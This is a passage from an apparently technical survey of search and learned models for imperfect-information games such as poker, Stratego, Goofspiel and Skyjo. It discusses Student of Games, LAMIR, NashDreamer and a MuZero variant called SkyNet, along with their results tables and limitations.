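where F is the number of nodes at the edge of the tree, ε the error of the value network, N the number of situations inside the tree that a player can distinguish, U the range of possible values, A the number of actions and T the number of CFR rounds. Four times as many rounds halve the second term if the tree stays the same size. The first term depends on the value network, and more rounds do nothing to reduce it.

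Student of Games uses one algorithm to play chess, Go, poker and the detective game Scotland Yard. In Scotland Yard, it won 55% of its games against the best earlier program, which uses determinization. It ran 400 simulations per move, while the earlier program ran 10 million. The earlier program did no better with 10 million simulations than with 1 million.

Student of Games's generality weakens its play in games without hidden information. In Go, it won 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero. Each round of CFR also revisits the whole growing tree, so the running time grows with the square of the number of rounds.

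#### Too many hands to list

ReBeL and Student of Games both need the rules to determine which hands are possible, what each action does and how to update the beliefs. They also have to list every hand a player might hold. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, but the board game Stratego, in which players hide the types of their pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

Newer programs avoid listing every possible hidden state. Ataraxos, a Stratego program by Sokota and colleagues, trains a second network to guess the hidden pieces, using self-play games in which the true pieces are known. To choose a move, it samples arrangements from this network, simulates play after each candidate move under each arrangement, and makes one small update to its policy to favour the moves that did well. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4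 draws. Training cost a few thousand dollars.

Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, present a search algorithm that doesn't require common knowledge and reached superhuman strength in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. Strong play doesn't always require search. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for the strategy game by self-play for seven days on four GPUs, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

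All of these programs had the rules or a fast simulator. Methods for MuZero's case, where the agent must also learn the model, are much less developed.

### Learning the model as well

An agent that records only its own actions can't learn the rules of a game it plays against an opponent. Holeček and Lisý (2026) explain in *NashDreamer* that the agent's model mixes the rules with the opponent's habits. If the opponent always plays scissors, the model learns that rock wins, which becomes wrong once the opponent changes strategy. Single-player MuZero had a similar weakness in chess because its model treated human players' replies as part of the environment.

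Holeček and Lisý trained models on a version of rock-paper-scissors where any win or loss involving paper counts double. A model trained on both players' moves learned the payoffs perfectly, while one trained on only one player's moves ended with a larger error than it had before training. The model therefore needs both players' actions during training, even though each player's policy may use only what that player sees.

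#### Search in a learned model: LAMIR

Kubíček and Lisý (2025) present LAMIR, probably the closest counterpart to MuZero for games with hidden information, in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*. Its representation function turns each player's own history into a latent state. Its dynamics function takes both latent states and both actions, and returns the next pair of latent states, the reward and whether the game has ended. Unlike MuZero, LAMIR has a third function that predicts the legal actions. Training includes a consistency loss like EfficientZero's.

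The number of histories that fit the public information can be very large, so LAMIR groups them. For each public situation, one network produces at most L representative latent states per player, and another assigns the player's real history to one of them. The networks learn to group histories by a chosen property, such as having the same legal actions or a similar policy.

At the edge of the search tree, LAMIR avoids public beliefs by letting each player choose among several ways to continue the game. A network predicts a value for every pair of choices. In the double-scissors game, if player 2's options were "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", each of player 1's moves would have three values instead of one. These values form the rows of the table above, and they are enough to find the 40/40/20 mixture. CFR then solves the resulting small game.

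The main tests used a version of Goofspiel, a game of bidding numbered cards for prizes, in which the opponent's bids stay hidden. With five cards per player, LAMIR was less exploitable than RNaD when L was large enough. RNaD learns a policy by self-play without search, and keeps it from cycling by penalizing departures from a reference policy. With more cards, computing exact exploitability takes too much computation, so Kubíček and Lisý had the two play each other. The table gives LAMIR's win rates for two ways of grouping histories.

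| Cards per player | Grouped by legal actions | Grouped by policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| 13 | 60.7% | 58.3% |
| 15 | 80.5% | 61.8% |

The reported margins of error are about 0.3 percentage points, roughly what chance alone would produce over 100,000 games, so they probably leave out the differences between training runs. Each version of LAMIR had only three runs. Which grouping works better also depends on the size of the game, so an implementer would have to try several.

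LAMIR has three important limits. It trains on complete games that include both players' private information, so although it doesn't need the rules, it does need a simulator or referee that reveals everything afterwards. Its model has no chance events, so it can't handle any game with a random deal, including poker. And grouping can make a player forget something it knew, which removes CFR's guarantee of convergence in games like Stratego and Battleship.

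The search also requires a lot of computation. With 30 representatives per player and 13 actions, one step of lookahead has up to 30² × 13² = 152,100 endings, and two steps have about 25.7 million, not counting the choices at the depth limit.

#### Imagined games: NashDreamer

Holeček and Lisý's NashDreamer learns a Dreamer-style model and uses it to generate training games, but does not search during play. The model takes both players' actions and observations as input, while each policy uses only its own player's history.

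They estimated exploitability in larger games by freezing a trained policy, training ten opponents against it from each seat, and adding up the best results. This gives a lower bound, since a stronger opponent might exist. The table shows the results, where lower is better, after 30,000 training batches for two learning methods, RNaD and MMD, each with and without the model.

| Method and game | Without the model | With the model |
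|---|---|---|
| RNaD, Goofspiel with 13 cards | 0.356 | 0.168 |
| RNaD, Battleship | 1.155 | 1.169 |
| MMD, Goofspiel with 13 cards | 0.732 | 0.763 |
| MMD, Battleship | 1.022 | 0.817 |

The model helped in two of the four cases and made little difference in the others. In Goofspiel, the two versions of RNaD won about equally often against each other, although one was apparently much easier to exploit. Win rates alone can therefore miss a serious weakness, and LAMIR's only results in the larger games are win rates.

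NashDreamer allows for chance, but its model failed on the deal in Leduc poker. Even a perfect model has a training loss of at least 1.1 times the entropy of each random event. A Leduc deal has up to 30 outcomes, so this part of the loss can reach 1.1 × log 30 = 3.74. A model that ignores the deal avoids it and is penalized only for reconstructing the cards badly, which can give a lower total loss. With the standard settings, NashDreamer did worse than RNaD alone. Reducing the weights behind the 1.1 factor fixed most of the problem, but the model still sometimes dealt both players the same card.

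No published method seems to combine a learned model, random deals and a search that is sound against an opponent with private cards.

### SkyNet: adding predictions to MuZero

*SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) keeps MuZero's search but changes what the latent state has to predict. Haile tests it on Skyjo, a card game in which each player starts with a grid of twelve cards, most of them face down, and tries to finish with the lowest total. Players replace cards in their grid with cards from the deck or the discard pile.

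SkyNet adds two output heads to MuZero's networks. One predicts which player will win, and the other predicts each player's final rank. The reasoning is that a latent state has to retain information about the hidden cards to predict the outcome well. Before any prediction, SkyNet also adds vectors to the latent state that identify the player whose prospects are being estimated, the player to move and the number of players. Haile calls this ego conditioning.

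Haile trained plain MuZero and SkyNet with the same settings, using 32 games per iteration and 200 to 600 simulations per move. The two played 1,000 games at each of five points in training.

| Training iteration | SkyNet's wins |
|---|---|
| 125 | 36.0% |
| 250 | 42.2% |
| 500 | 66.8% |
| 750 | 74.2% |
| 1,000 | 75.3% |

SkyNet was weaker than MuZero early in training, perhaps because its extra losses compete with MuZero's own while data is scarce. Against hand-written opponents, it won 72.0% of its games on average over training, compared with 46.6% for plain MuZero. With only 4 games per iteration, both agents were unstable, SkyNet more so.

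Haile tested whether the latent states contained the hidden cards by fitting linear models, known as probes, to latent states from 44,179 decisions. The probes predicted the total of the player's own face-down cards and the total of the opponent's. A probe's R-squared is 1 if it predicts perfectly, 0 if it does no better than guessing the average, and negative if it does worse. For plain MuZero, R-squared was negative for both totals. For SkyNet, it was also negative for both before ego conditioning, but after conditioning it rose to 0.076 for the player's own cards and 0.168 for the opponent's.

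Even these values are surprisingly low. A Skyjo card is worth about 5 on average, so the number of face-down cards is a good predictor of their total. If that number were spread evenly between 0 and 10, predicting the total from it would give an R-squared of about 0.74. The probes could read the number of face-down cards from all the latent states with an R-squared of at least 0.75, so they should have predicted the totals much better than they did. The probing method may be at fault, so the result is weak evidence about what information either agent's latent states contain.

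Haile also switched off ego conditioning in the trained network, and the full version beat the altered one in 81.1% of games at iteration 1,000. This shows that the network relies on ego conditioning, but removing a part that a network was trained with usually damages it. Nobody has trained versions with only the new heads or only ego conditioning, so the source of SkyNet's advantage remains unknown. Haile tested only two-player games and did not compare SkyNet with a search over beliefs.

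Skyjo also lacks most of what makes poker hard. A player's face-down cards are hidden from their owner too, and the only private information is a card just drawn from the deck, so players have almost nothing to bluff about. The main difficulties are unseen cards and chance. SkyNet's search has no chance nodes, so it cannot plan to draw from the deck and then keep the card if it is good or discard it if it is bad.
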